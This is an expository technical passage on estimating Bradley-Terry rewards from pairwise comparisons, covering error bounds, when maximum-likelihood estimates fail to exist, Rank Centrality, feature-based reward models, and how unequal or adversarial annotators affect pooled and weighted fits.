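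Both results need many comparisons, and earlier theory for sparse data mostly assumed that every pair was equally likely to be compared. Han and colleagues dropped that assumption in October 2026. They prove that, for large K and with probability at least 1 − 1/K², the error in every gap r_i − r_j is at most a constant times

√(e^κ R_ij log K) + e^κ (log K)²/λ_2.

κ is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards, R_ij is the effective resistance, and both R_ij and λ_2 come from the graph with each comparison weighted by p(1 − p). The theorem assumes that κ stays bounded and that λ_2 grows faster than (log K)², but it doesn't limit how unevenly the comparisons are spread. If every pair has some minimum chance of being compared, and K times that minimum grows faster than (log K)², the largest error tends to zero.

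The first term is the random error, which for a well-connected graph depends mainly on how many comparisons i and j took part in. The second term covers what the linear approximation leaves out, including the bias of maximum likelihood. To show that it can matter, Han and colleagues take two central items with rewards of log 2 and −log 2, and compare each of them L times with every other item, all of which have reward zero. The error in the gap between the two central items is approximately

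3Z/√((K − 2)L) + 3/(4L),

where Z is a standard normal variable. Adding items reduces the random part but not the bias. With 2,048 items and L = 50, the bias is 0.015 and the standard deviation 0.009. An error that small rarely matters in itself, though it can invalidate a confidence interval.

For more typical data, the effective resistance seems to be enough to estimate the error. Han and colleagues simulated results on the actual schedule of 124,005 matches among 1,076 tennis players. For nine pairs they examined closely, the error missed by the linear approximation had an average size of 2% to 10% of the square root of the resistance. The rule of thumb predicts a standard error of about 0.19 for each gap, but the resistances mostly give values between 0.15 and 0.45, because some players had few matches and many matches were uneven.

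Even in a balanced design, the largest error exceeds the typical one because there are many items. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2020) studies random graphs in which each pair is included with probability q and, if included, compared L times. It assumes that rewards have a bounded range and that q is at least a constant times (log K)/K, roughly the level needed to connect the graph. With high probability, the sum of squared errors is at most a constant times 1/(qL), and the largest squared error is at most a constant times (log K)/(KqL). Since N is about K²qL/2, these bounds are on the order of K/N per item on average and K log K/N for the worst item. If the typical error is 0.2, the largest error under a normal approximation is about 0.55 among 100 items and 0.8 among 10,000.

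Identifying the best items can therefore take more comparisons than estimating rewards with a small average error. Chen, Gao and Zhang also derive the exact threshold, for large K, at which maximum likelihood identifies the top k items without a mistake. For 100 items with a gap of 0.5 between the tenth and the eleventh, and little spread otherwise, their formula gives about 22,000 comparisons. This is a rough guide, since 100 items is not a large number for this theory.

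### When no finite estimate exists

Ford's condition fails, and no finite estimate exists, whenever an item or a group of items never loses to the rest.

The chance that a dataset has no finite estimate depends heavily on the number of comparisons, N. With 100 nearly equal items and 500 random comparisons, about 1.3 items are expected to win or lose every comparison, and roughly three datasets in four have no finite estimate. That share drops to about 18% if each item is compared exactly ten times, and to below 1% with 1,000 random comparisons. Strong items can still prevent a finite estimate at larger N, since an item whose reward is 4 above all its opponents' has a 16% chance of winning a hundred comparisons in a row.

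A weak link in the graph has the same effect. Suppose workers compare every pair within each of two batches of 50 similar items, but only one pair that connects the batches. If the 5,000 comparisons are spread evenly over these pairs, the connecting pair is compared about twice. Half the time both answers favour the same item, and the estimated difference between the batches is then infinite.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* gives a condition that an analyst can check before collecting data, using assumed rewards. If the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the information matrix for K items is at least 2 log K, the probability that the estimate does not exist is at most 2/√K. The condition is cautious for small problems. With 100 similar items, it requires about 1,800 evenly spread comparisons and guarantees only that the probability of failure is at most 20%.

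The usual remedy is regularisation, which keeps the estimates finite but pulls them towards zero. A ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2)Σr_i² from the log-likelihood. In a balanced design with near-even matches, it multiplies each estimate by about J/(J + λ), where J = N/(2(K − 1)) is the information per item. For 100 items whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, this approximation gives the following errors.

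| Comparisons | Penalty λ | Shrinkage | Typical error with penalty | Typical error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 28% | 0.53 | 0.63, if finite |
| 5,000 | 1 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 28% | 0.32 | 0.20 |

A mild penalty helps when data are scarce but soon makes no difference as comparisons accumulate. A heavy penalty makes the estimates worse, because it adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing variance. Shrinking all the rewards by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged, but in an unbalanced design the items with few comparisons shrink most, which can change the order. Earlier proofs of optimal accuracy needed a penalty or a limit on the rewards. Chen, Gao and Zhang showed that plain maximum likelihood achieves the same rates under their assumptions, so with plenty of data there is no statistical reason to add a penalty.

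Restricting the estimated rewards to a range from −B to B also guarantees a finite estimate, but it introduces bias at the edges. If an item's true reward is exactly B and its standard error would otherwise be 0.2, capping the estimate at B lowers its average by about 0.08. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) proves that allowing a wider range than the true one reduces this bias while keeping the minimax rate of accuracy.

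### Rank Centrality

Rank Centrality estimates rewards from a random walk over the items instead of maximising a likelihood. At item i, the walker picks at random one of the items compared with i. It moves there with probability proportional to the share of their comparisons that item i lost, and otherwise stays at i. The long-run share of time spent at each item estimates its weight e^(r_i) up to a common factor, and the logarithm of that share estimates the reward up to an additive constant.

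If A beats B 73% of the time, a walker at B is 2.7 times as likely to move to A as a walker at A is to move to B. The walker therefore spends 2.7 times as long at A, and the reward gap is log 2.7, or about 1. With more items, Bradley-Terry probabilities still make moves between each pair equally frequent in both directions over the long run, so the same calculation applies.

*Rank Centrality* proves that the number of comparisons needed grows as K times a power of log K, divided by the square of the graph's spectral gap, which measures how quickly the walk mixes. This is close to the best possible when pairs are chosen at random, and both methods have the same rates for average and worst-item error if the range of rewards is bounded. The random-walk method also has the existence problem, because a walk that reaches an undefeated item never leaves it.

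The methods differ in their constants. Chen, Gao and Zhang calculate an effective variance for each method, and the number of comparisons needed to identify the top items is proportional to it. Their formulas give these worst-case values for finding the top quarter.

| Range of the rewards | Maximum likelihood | Rank Centrality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 37 |

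At a range of 4, Rank Centrality can need 2.8 times as many comparisons as maximum likelihood. An earlier experiment found the two methods almost identical, but it used only two reward values, which were close together, so its conditions were similar to those in the first row. When Chen, Gao and Zhang simulated more varied rewards, maximum likelihood did better in every setting they tried.

The difference becomes extreme when rewards rise steadily along a chain. With 100 items and a gap of 1 between neighbours, the walker should spend e^99, or about 10^43, times as long at the best item as at the worst. Chen points out that tiny errors in the estimated shares of time then make the reward estimates for the weaker items useless. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem because it works as long as the gaps between compared items are moderate. It is the better default, and Rank Centrality is a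 reasonable alternative when the rewards span a narrow range.

### Rewards computed from features

Language-model developers often compare two responses to a prompt once and never compare either one with any other response. With 5,000 such comparisons among 10,000 responses, the comparison graph consists of 5,000 disconnected pairs, and no response has a finite Bradley-Terry estimate.

Reward models avoid this by computing the reward from features of the item. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that response i beats response j as σ(r(x_i) − r(x_j)), where x_i describes the prompt and response together and r is a function shared by all items. Every comparison therefore helps to estimate r, which can also score responses that no worker has seen.

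The simplest case is a linear reward, r(x) = x · v, with d features. It has d coefficients in place of a separate reward for each item, and each comparison adds p(1 − p)(x_i − x_j)(x_i − x_j)ᵀ to the information about those coefficients. For near-even matches, the mean squared error of the estimated reward gap, averaged over the compared pairs, is 4d/N if the comparisons are varied enough to determine every coefficient. If each item has its own indicator feature, K − 1 coefficients are free and the error is 4(K − 1)/N, as before.

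With 5,000 comparisons, the typical gap error is 0.2 with 50 features and 0.9 with 1,000. The error no longer depends on the number of responses. It is similar for new pairs that resemble those already compared, but can be much larger for pairs that differ in ways the data rarely covered.

These figures assume that the true rewards are a linear function of the features. If workers care about accuracy and no feature reflects it, more comparisons will not remove the resulting error. If workers only compare responses to the same prompt, part of the reward function also remains undetermined. Adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to the rewards does not change the probability that a worker prefers one response to another, so we cannot tell from the data whether a good answer to one question deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another.

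Reward models for language models are usually neural networks, which can have far more parameters than there are comparisons, so 4d/N gives no useful estimate of their error. Their flexibility also brings back the problem that a maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist. If each pair appears once and the network can give every winner a higher reward than its loser, then scaling those rewards up always increases the likelihood. No finite rewards maximize it, so the size of the fitted reward gaps depends on the penalty or on when training stops.

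## How unequal workers change the error in rewards

When workers differ in competency, an analyst can pool their comparisons as if all workers were equally competent or give the better workers more weight. To see the most that weighting could achieve, suppose the analyst knows every competency. The workers follow the slope model, scaled so that β = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, and each comparison goes to a randomly chosen worker.

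### Pooling and weighting when gaps are small

For a small reward gap g, σ(βg) is approximately 1/2 + βg/4. Averaged over a randomly chosen worker, this becomes 1/2 + β̄g/4, where β̄ is the mean competency. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same probability for a gap of β̄g, so a pooled fit recovers all the rewards multiplied by β̄. The answers are still close to coin tosses, so the variance of these shrunken rewards is the usual 2K/N. Dividing them by β̄ restores the original scale and gives

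pooled variance per item ≈ 2K/(N β̄²).

For the weighted fit, take n comparisons of a single pair and let y be 1 if the worker prefers item i and −1 otherwise. The mean of y is about β_s g/2 and its variance is about 1. If worker s's answers get weight w_s, the estimate

ĝ = 2 Σ w_s y / Σ w_s β_s

is unbiased, with variance 4 Σ w_s² / (Σ w_s β_s)². Equal weights give 4/(n β̄²). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the variance is smallest when the weights are proportional to the competencies, which gives 4/(n × mean of β²). The same substitution works for K items:

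weighted variance per item ≈ 2K/(N × mean of β²).

A worker with half another's competency gets half the weight and contributes a quarter of the information. A spammer gets no weight, and an adversarial worker gets negative weight, which reverses their answers. In *Ranking a Set of Objects using Heterogeneous Workers*, Nordio, Tarable and Leonardi (2023) find the same dependence on squared competency in a Bayesian version of the Cramér-Rao bound, which averages over assumed distributions of rewards and competencies.

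The ratio of the two variances is the mean of β² divided by β̄², which equals 1 plus the squared ratio of the competencies' standard deviation to their mean. If the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, pooling requires 4% more comparisons.

### Three crowds

The table shows the results of these formulas for a perfect crowd and three imperfect ones. The last two columns give the number of comparisons needed to estimate the rewards of 100 items with a typical error of 0.2 each.

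| Competencies | Pooled variance | Weighted variance | Comparisons, pooled | Comparisons, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 2K/N | 2K/N | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 8K/N | 6K/N | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Half 1, half 0 | 8K/N | 4K/N | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | No limit | 6K/N | No number is enough | 15,000 |

When competencies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, knowing them exactly reduces the variance by only a quarter. Most of the extra variance relative to a perfect crowd remains, because weighting can't make poor workers' answers more informative.

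The crowd of perfect workers and spammers has the same mean competency, so pooling does equally badly. Weighting halves the variance here because it discards the spammers' answers and gives the perfect workers' answers full weight.

In the last crowd, adversarial workers cancel out the others in a pooled fit, while a weighted fit uses both groups and needs three times the data of a perfect crowd. A real crowd of this kind won't have a mean competency of exactly zero. With 500 workers, the mean is typically about 0.026 above or below zero, so pooling needs roughly 500 times as many comparisons as weighting. Half of such crowds have a negative mean, and their pooled rankings converge on the reverse of the true ranking with more data.

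For the deliberately mixed panel of eight language-model judges described earlier, the formulas suggest that pooling answers requires about 50% more comparisons than weighting them. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* fitted the weighted and pooled models to this panel's comparisons. The weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with a reference ranking, compared with 0.83 for the pooled ranking. However, the reference ranking came from a weighted fit to the full dataset, which favours the weighted method.

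The amount of data that pooling needs grows quickly as good workers become rarer. If a share q of the workers are perfect and the rest are spammers, pooling needs 1/q² times the data of a perfect crowd, and weighting needs 1/q times. With one perfect worker in ten, pooling needs 100 times the data and weighting needs 10 times. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) found the same two rates for yes-or-no labelling, where majority voting takes the place of the pooled fit. Their algorithm achieves the better rate without knowing the workers' reliabilities, provided that workers are right more often than wrong on average.

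A simpler alternative to weighting is to drop the worst workers and pool the rest. With competencies uniform on [0, 1], the best cut-off is 1/3, and dropping everyone below it reduces the variance from 8K/N to 6.75K/N, more than half the reduction from ideal weighting. If the analyst can identify these workers early and reassign their comparisons to the others, the variance falls to 4.5K/N, which is lower than any weighting of the original answers can achieve.

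*Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) removes inaccurate workers from the pool while the comparisons are still coming in. This requires the same workers to be available throughout. Karger and colleagues assumed that workers come once and never return, and proved that choosing tasks adaptively can't improve the rate in that case.

### The error that more data does not remove

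Pooling shrinks the rewards by a constant factor only when the gaps are small. At larger gaps the factor varies, because an average of logistic curves with different slopes is not logistic. The table shows the gap calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula from the average win rate of one pair, for two crowds that each have a mean competency of 0.5.

| True gap | If pooling only halved it | β uniform on [0, 1] | Half perfect, half spammers |
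|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 2.36 | 1.10 |

In the crowd with spammers, the better item never wins more than 75% of the time, so the inferred reward gap never exceeds log 3, or about 1.10. A single rescaling therefore cannot correct both the small and the large gaps.

The pooled estimates also depend on which pairs the workers compared. Suppose this crowd compares three items with rewards 4, 2 and 0. If it compares only neighbouring items, the fitted gap between the best and the worst approaches 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60. If it compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted gap approaches 1.26, which lies between 1.60 and the 1.05 implied by comparing the best and the worst directly. Doubling the fitted gaps to correct for the mean competency gives 3.2 and 2.5, but the true gap is 4.

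More comparisons don't correct these values. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* describes such results as "more confidently wrong" because the confidence intervals shrink around a biased estimate. A weighted fit with the right competencies doesn't have this bias.

The variance formulas become less accurate at large gaps too. A comparison contributes β²p(1 − p) to the information about the gap, and p(1 − p) falls faster with the gap for a more competent worker. At a gap of 4, a perfect worker contributes 0.018 and a worker with competency 0.5 contributes 0.026. The perfect worker's answer helps establish which item is better but gives little information about how much better it is.

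### Why a balanced design keeps the right order

A pooled fit can still rank the items correctly. Like any Bradley-Terry fit, it matches each item's expected wins to its actual wins. If all pairs are compared equally often, an item with a higher fitted reward has more expected wins, because it has a better chance against every opponent. The pooled fit therefore ranks items by their number of wins, whether or not the model is true.

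*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and uniformly sampled pairs, the fitted rewards have the same order as the items' Borda counts. An item's Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is its average probability of beating each of the other items. The theorem covers any influence on the answers that the fitted model leaves out, including which worker gave them.

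Better items win more often if no competency is negative and some are positive, because the average of σ(β_s g) then increases with the reward gap g. Of two items, the one with the higher reward has a better average chance against every third item and beats the other more than half the time. Its Borda count is therefore higher, and with enough data the pooled ranking is correct.

When some workers are adversarial, a positive mean competency guarantees the right order only for small gaps. Suppose that 40% of workers have a competency of 1 and 60% have −0.5, for a mean of 0.1. At a gap of 1, the better item wins 52% of the time. At a gap of 4, it wins only 46%, because the competent minority is already right almost every time, while the weak adversaries are now wrong 88% of the time. If these were the only two items, the pooled fit would reverse them. The order is correct at every gap if each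 adversarial worker can be paired with a different worker of exactly opposite competency, and at least one worker with positive competency is left over. Each pair cancels exactly, since σ(βg) + σ(−βg) = 1.

The guarantee also depends on the fitting method and the amount of data. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) shows that when the model is false, a Bradley-Terry ranking can contradict the Borda ranking even on a complete graph. By the argument above, this can't happen if the model is fitted by maximum likelihood with equal comparison counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that reward models for language models only approximate the Borda order, because they are fitted to a sparse sample of comparisons and must generalise across prompts and responses.

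### When poor workers compare particular pairs

The argument fails if a worker's competency is related to the pairs they compare. Suppose items A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Workers with a competency of 0.1 make all the comparisons that involve A, and perfect workers compare B with C. Each pair is compared 1,000 times.

| Pair | Worker competency | Win rate of the better item |
|---|---|---|
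| A and B | 0.1 | 52% |
| A and C | 0.1 | 55% |
| B and C | 1 | 73% |

The expected number of wins is about 1,075 for A and 1,206 for B, so the pooled fit ranks B first. The fitted rewards are about 0.10 for A, 0.28 for B and −0.39 for C. The gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.05, so the reversal looks well established. It occurs even though no worker is adversarial and every pair was compared equally often.

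A weighted fit with known competencies would give the correct gap of 1 on average, with a standard error of 0.45. This large error is appropriate because almost no competent workers judged A.

This kind of assignment can arise unintentionally. Karger and colleagues note that workers on Mechanical Turk usually choose their own tasks, so careless workers may cluster on the pairs that are quickest to judge. Assigning workers to pairs at random prevents the problem in this example.

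Even with random assignment, the pooled fit can rank items incorrectly if the design leaves out pairs. Suppose four items have rewards A = 4, B = 3, D = 1.5 and C = 0, and the crowd of half perfect workers and half spammers compares only A with C, B with D, and D with C. The inferred gap between A and C is 1.05. The inferred gap between B and C is 1.32, the sum of two steps of 0.66 each. The pooled fit therefore ranks B above A, because the spammers shrink the one wide gap more than the two narrower ones combined.

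*Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need competencies. It looks for the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons, and assumes only that every worker is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. In the example with three items, the majority favours the better item of each pair, so this method would usually put A first. It estimates the items' order but not their rewards, and it uses the data less efficiently when the Bradley-Terry model is true. In simulations where that model was true, with 100 items and 10,000 comparisons, it misordered 6.5% of pairs, compared with 3.8% for a Bradley-Terry fit.

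### The price of estimating the competencies

So far the weighted fit has used known competencies, but in practice they have to be estimated from the same comparisons as the rewards. If worker s makes n comparisons and the rewards have variance v, the estimate of β_s has a variance of about 2/(nv) even when the rewards are known, and this error carries over into the weights.

The formula for the variance under arbitrary weights shows what this costs. Let B be the mean of β², and suppose for simplicity that the errors in the weights are independent of the answers being weighted. The variance per reward is then about

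(2K/(N B)) × (1 + 2/(nvB)).

Estimated weights do better than pooling only if 2/(nv) < B·Var(β)/β̄², where Var(β) is the variance of the competencies. For rewards with a variance of 1, this requires more than 18 comparisons per worker when competencies are uniform on [0, 1], and more than four when half the workers are perfect and half are spammers. Rough estimates are therefore worth using to detect spammers, but not to adjust for modest differences in competency. When competencies are uniform on [−1, 1], even very noisy weights do better than pooling, because pooling retains almost no signal.

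The next table gives the variance per reward, in units of K/N, for competencies uniform on [0, 1]. The last column uses competency estimates moved towards the crowd's mean, with noisier estimates moved further.

| Comparisons per worker | Pooled | Estimated weights | Weights shrunk towards the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 7.6 |
| 18 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

With four comparisons per worker, weighting workers without shrinkage gives nearly twice the variance of a pooled fit. Shrinking the weights towards the mean removes this increase, because the weights become nearly equal when the data contain little information about individual workers.

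Shrinking competencies towards zero, as Shejole and colleagues do with a Gaussian prior, multiplies them by about the same factor if all workers have made similar sets of comparisons, so the workers' relative weights hardly change. It helps when some workers have made far fewer comparisons than others, because it shrinks those workers' competencies more.

These figures are rough, and probably too favourable to estimated weights when n is small. They use the small-gap approximation for rewards that are not especially close together, and they ignore that a joint fit uses each answer to estimate both the rewards and the worker's competency. A worker whose few answers happen to agree with the current reward estimates gets a high competency, which pulls those estimates further towards the worker's answers. Among 250 spammers who make four comparisons each, about 16 will agree with the fitted order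 every time. Maximum likelihood gives each of them an infinite competency unless a prior or a limit prevents it.

Nordio and colleagues' bound on the error in the rewards is the same whether or not the competencies are known, because the rewards and competencies separate in their information matrix. The bound therefore doesn't include the error added by having to estimate the competencies. It is only a lower limit, and the error of an actual fit can be far above it when each worker makes few comparisons.

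The trade-off helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. In simulations without adversarial workers, Shejole and colleagues found that pooled fits ranked items better than joint fits when comparisons were scarce. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* found that weighting language-model judges helped most at small and moderate sample sizes. Shejole and colleagues' sparsest 100-item dataset had 2,000 comparisons from 500 workers, or four per worker. The language-model experiment used 4 to 16 judges, so 2,000 comparisons would have given each judge at least 125.

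## How accurately each worker's competency can be estimated

An analyst can learn far more about a worker's competency from 125 comparisons than from four. The difference is easiest to calculate when the analyst already knows the rewards.

### The information in one worker's answers

Suppose worker s compares two items whose rewards differ by d. Under the slope model, the worker picks the better one with probability σ(β_s d). The Fisher information that this answer contributes about β_s is d²σ′(β_s d), where σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) is the derivative of σ. The factor d² appears because a small change in β_s changes the log-odds of the answer by d times as much. Over the worker's n_s comparisons, the information adds up to

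I(β_s) = Σ d² σ′(β_s d),

and the standard error is about 1/√I(β_s).

If the rewards have a root mean square of 1 and the pairs are random, d² averages about 2. For a worker with a competency near zero, σ′ is about 1/4, so each comparison contributes 1/2 and

standard error ≈ √(2/n_s).

The error in a worker's estimated competency is 0.2 with 50 comparisons and 0.8 with three. The error is larger for competent workers because more of their answers are nearly certain beforehand. The table assumes normally distributed rewards.

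| True competency | 3 comparisons | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Fifty comparisons are enough to tell a typical spammer from a worker with a competency of 1. Separating competencies of 0.8 and 1 by two standard errors would take about 900 comparisons from each worker.

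Three comparisons give very little information about a worker's competency. In one simulation by Shejole and colleagues, 8,000 workers made 25,000 comparisons, or about three each. Their competencies were spread evenly between −1 and 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58, and the error in each estimate was larger than this variation between workers. The first column of the table understates the problem, because a spammer with three comparisons has a one-in-four chance of an infinite estimate, positive or negative.

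### Which pairs reveal competency

The information also depends strongly on the gap. This table gives the number of comparisons at a single gap needed to reduce the standard error to 0.2.

| Reward gap | Competency 0 | Competency 1 | Competency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 430 | 510 |
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 240 |
| 2 | 25 | 60 | 350 |
| 4 | 6 | 90 | 4,700 |

When two items have similar rewards, it takes many answers to tell a competent worker from a spammer. At a reward gap of 0.5, a worker with a competency of 1 is right 62% of the time and a spammer 50%. Pairs with a large gap make spammers quick to identify, but they don't help distinguish good workers from excellent ones, because at a gap of 4 a worker with a competency of 1 is already right 98% of the time and a worker with a competency of 2 almost always.

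The most informative gap for measuring a worker is 2.4/|β_s|, at which a worker with positive competency is right 92% of the time. Nordio and colleagues obtain the same constant when choosing who should judge a given pair, finding that the best worker for measuring a gap d has a competency of 2.4/d. They therefore recommend giving the closest pairs to the most competent workers, which is also a good way to measure those workers.

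*Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that a language-model judge's inconsistency on close pairs should predict little about the accuracy of its rankings, and that pairs far apart provide the useful signal. The table supports this for poor judges. For a judge with a competency of 2, however, pairs at a gap of 4 are only one-thirteenth as informative as pairs at a gap of 2.

### The Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound

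In practice the rewards are unknown too. Nordio and colleagues treat the rewards and competencies as independent draws from known prior distributions, and derive a lower bound on the mean squared error averaged over those draws. Unlike the ordinary Cramér-Rao bound, it also covers biased estimators. For a competency, it is

E[(β̂_s − β_s)²] ≥ 1/(n_s E[d²σ′(βd)] + b_β).

The expectation on the right averages the information per comparison over all gaps and competencies that the priors allow. The term b_β is the information in the prior, which for a normal prior is 1 divided by its variance. If competencies have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and rewards have a standard normal prior, the typical error is 0.58 before any data. The bound is 0.49 after three comparisons and 0.21 after 50.

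The bound for the rewards comes from inverting a separate matrix. To form this matrix, take the Laplacian with each comparison weighted by E[β²σ′(βd)] and add the prior's information about a reward to every diagonal entry.

The two bounds separate because of a symmetry in the prior. For a single comparison, the entry of the information matrix that links the reward gap d to the competency β is βdσ′(βd), which changes sign when d does. Both rewards come from the same prior, so d and −d are equally likely and the entry averages to zero.

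For a particular set of rewards, the entries don't cancel. The best item has a positive gap in every comparison, so its entries all have the same sign for a worker with positive competency, and overestimating that competency goes together with underestimating the gaps. The data also cannot determine the common scale of the rewards and competencies. Only the priors can, and with 100 items and a normal prior of known variance, they leave it uncertain by up to 7%. The Bayesian bound nevertheless tends to zero as comparisons accumulate, because averaging has removed the link between rewards and competencies.

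Rewards and competencies remain partly coupled even after the scale is fixed by convention. If a worker makes only one comparison and nothing is known about their competency, the answer gives no information about the rewards, because for any nonzero reward gap β_s can be chosen to give any probability between 0 and 1. When a worker compares n_s pairs with no items in common, not knowing their competency removes 1/n_s of the information about rewards, which is a quarter for four comparisons and 2% for fifty. The Bayesian bound accounts for all of this loss.

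The bound is also loose because it averages the information before inverting it. Suppose half the workers have competencies close to 0 and half close to 2. With known rewards and many comparisons, the average squared error of their estimated competencies is about 8.9/n_s, but the bound gives only 3.6/n_s. *MSE-based analysis of optimal tuning functions predicts phenomena observed in sensory neurons* (2010) attributes this gap to Jensen's inequality, by which the inverse of an average is smaller than the average of the inverses. More data doesn't close the gap. Bacharach, Fritsche and colleagues develop tighter bounds for such cases in *Some Results on Tighter Bayesian Lower Bounds on the Mean-Square Error* (2019), and *Integrated Communication and Bayesian Estimation of Fixed Channel States* (2025) notes that the standard bound is attainable in large samples only if the information is the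 same for every parameter value. So it isn't surprising that QUITE, the fitting algorithm of Nordio and colleagues, typically has a squared error in the rewards three to five times the bound.

### More comparisons, more items or more workers

The next table starts from 100 items and 100 workers with 50 comparisons each, and shows how the reward and competency errors change when one quantity is multiplied by four. Competencies are uniform on [−1, 1]. The figures use the small-gap approximations. The reward error is calculated as if the competencies were known, and the competency error as if the rewards were known.

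| Change | Total comparisons | Comparisons per worker | Reward error | Competency error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| More comparisons per worker | 20,000 | 200 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| More items | 5,000 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| More workers, same total | 5,000 | 12.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| More workers, 50 comparisons each | 20,000 | 50 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

More comparisons per worker reduce the errors in both the estimated competencies and the estimated rewards. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* proves that with fixed numbers of items and workers, both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, as long as every worker has some chance of comparing every pair.

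If the number of comparisons stays the same, adding items makes the reward estimates less accurate. The competency estimates then become less accurate too, because the analyst measures workers against those rewards. If the reward estimates come from other workers and have a typical error of ε, rescaling them to a root mean square of 1 makes the estimated competencies too small by a factor of about √(1 + ε²). The estimates are 6% too low in the first row and 18% too low with 400 items. Estimates for workers who compared similar pairs shrink by the same factor, so those workers' ranking doesn't change.

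Adding workers improves the reward estimates only if they bring more comparisons. In the last row, the new workers halve the reward error, but each also adds an unknown competency. Only that worker's own 50 answers bear directly on it, so the competency error would stay at 0.2 even with a million such workers. It is common to have many workers but few answers from each. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a platform may collect many comparisons but still have difficulty getting repeated ones from any single user.

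### Incidental parameters

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that when some of a model's unknowns grow in number with the data, maximum likelihood can estimate the others wrongly. In their best-known example, someone measures each of many objects twice with the same instrument to estimate the variance of the instrument's error. Each object's unknown size is an incidental parameter. As the number of objects grows, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to half the true variance, because each fitted size lies exactly midway between its two measurements. *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) attributes the problem to the model rather than to maximum likelihood, and recommends reformulating the model so that the number of unknowns no longer grows.

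The same problem arises in educational testing. In the Rasch model, a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b). *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) describes this as a Bradley-Terry model in which people compete only against questions. Joint maximum likelihood, which fits all the abilities and difficulties together, is inconsistent if the number of questions is fixed, meaning the estimates don't converge to the true values as more people take the test.

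A test with two questions shows why. Anyone who gets both right or both wrong receives an infinite fitted ability and provides no information about the difficulties. Anyone who gets exactly one right receives an ability midway between the two fitted difficulties, so the model gives them a probability of σ(fitted gap/2) of having answered the easier question correctly. The true share who do so is σ(true gap). Fitting the model sets these equal, which makes the fitted gap twice the true one.

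Joint maximum likelihood can do worse in the slope model. Suppose that every worker compares A with B and B with C once, that A is better than B by as much as B is better than C, and that all workers are equally competent. If the fitted gaps are equal, the two answers of a worker who gets one comparison right and the other wrong have a joint probability of at most 1/4. If the fitted gap between A and B is much wider than the other, a suitable competency makes a correct answer nearly certain on the first comparison and gives either answer a probability near 1/2 on the second. The joint probability then approaches 1/2 for workers who got only the first comparison right, and no worker's joint probability falls. The likelihood therefore keeps increasing as the fitted gaps become more unequal, so even with infinitely many workers, the method estimates one gap to be infinitely wider than the other.

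Two comparisons per worker is an extreme case, and the distortion shrinks as each worker makes more. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2017) proves that a constrained joint fit of test data is consistent when the numbers of questions and people both grow, even if many responses are missing. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) considers people who answer each question with low probability. For comparisons, these results suggest that a joint fit is consistent if the number of answers per worker grows with the number of workers.

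### Averaging over competencies

*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes two standard ways test designers get around the problem. One is conditional likelihood, which considers only people with the same number of correct answers. In the Rasch model, this removes their abilities from the formula, and in the example with two questions it gives the correct gap. This doesn't work in the slope model, because one would have to condition on the sum of the gaps a worker got right minus the sum of those they got wrong, which depends on the unknown rewards.

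The other method, marginal likelihood, does carry over. It assumes that competencies follow some distribution f and averages each worker's likelihood over it:

L(r) = Π_s ∫ f(β) Π σ(β(r_winner − r_loser)) dβ,

where the inner product runs over the comparisons of worker s. The unknowns are now the rewards and perhaps a few numbers that describe f, such as its mean and variance, so they don't multiply as workers join. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, connect this approach with empirical Bayes, in which the analyst estimates the prior from the data.

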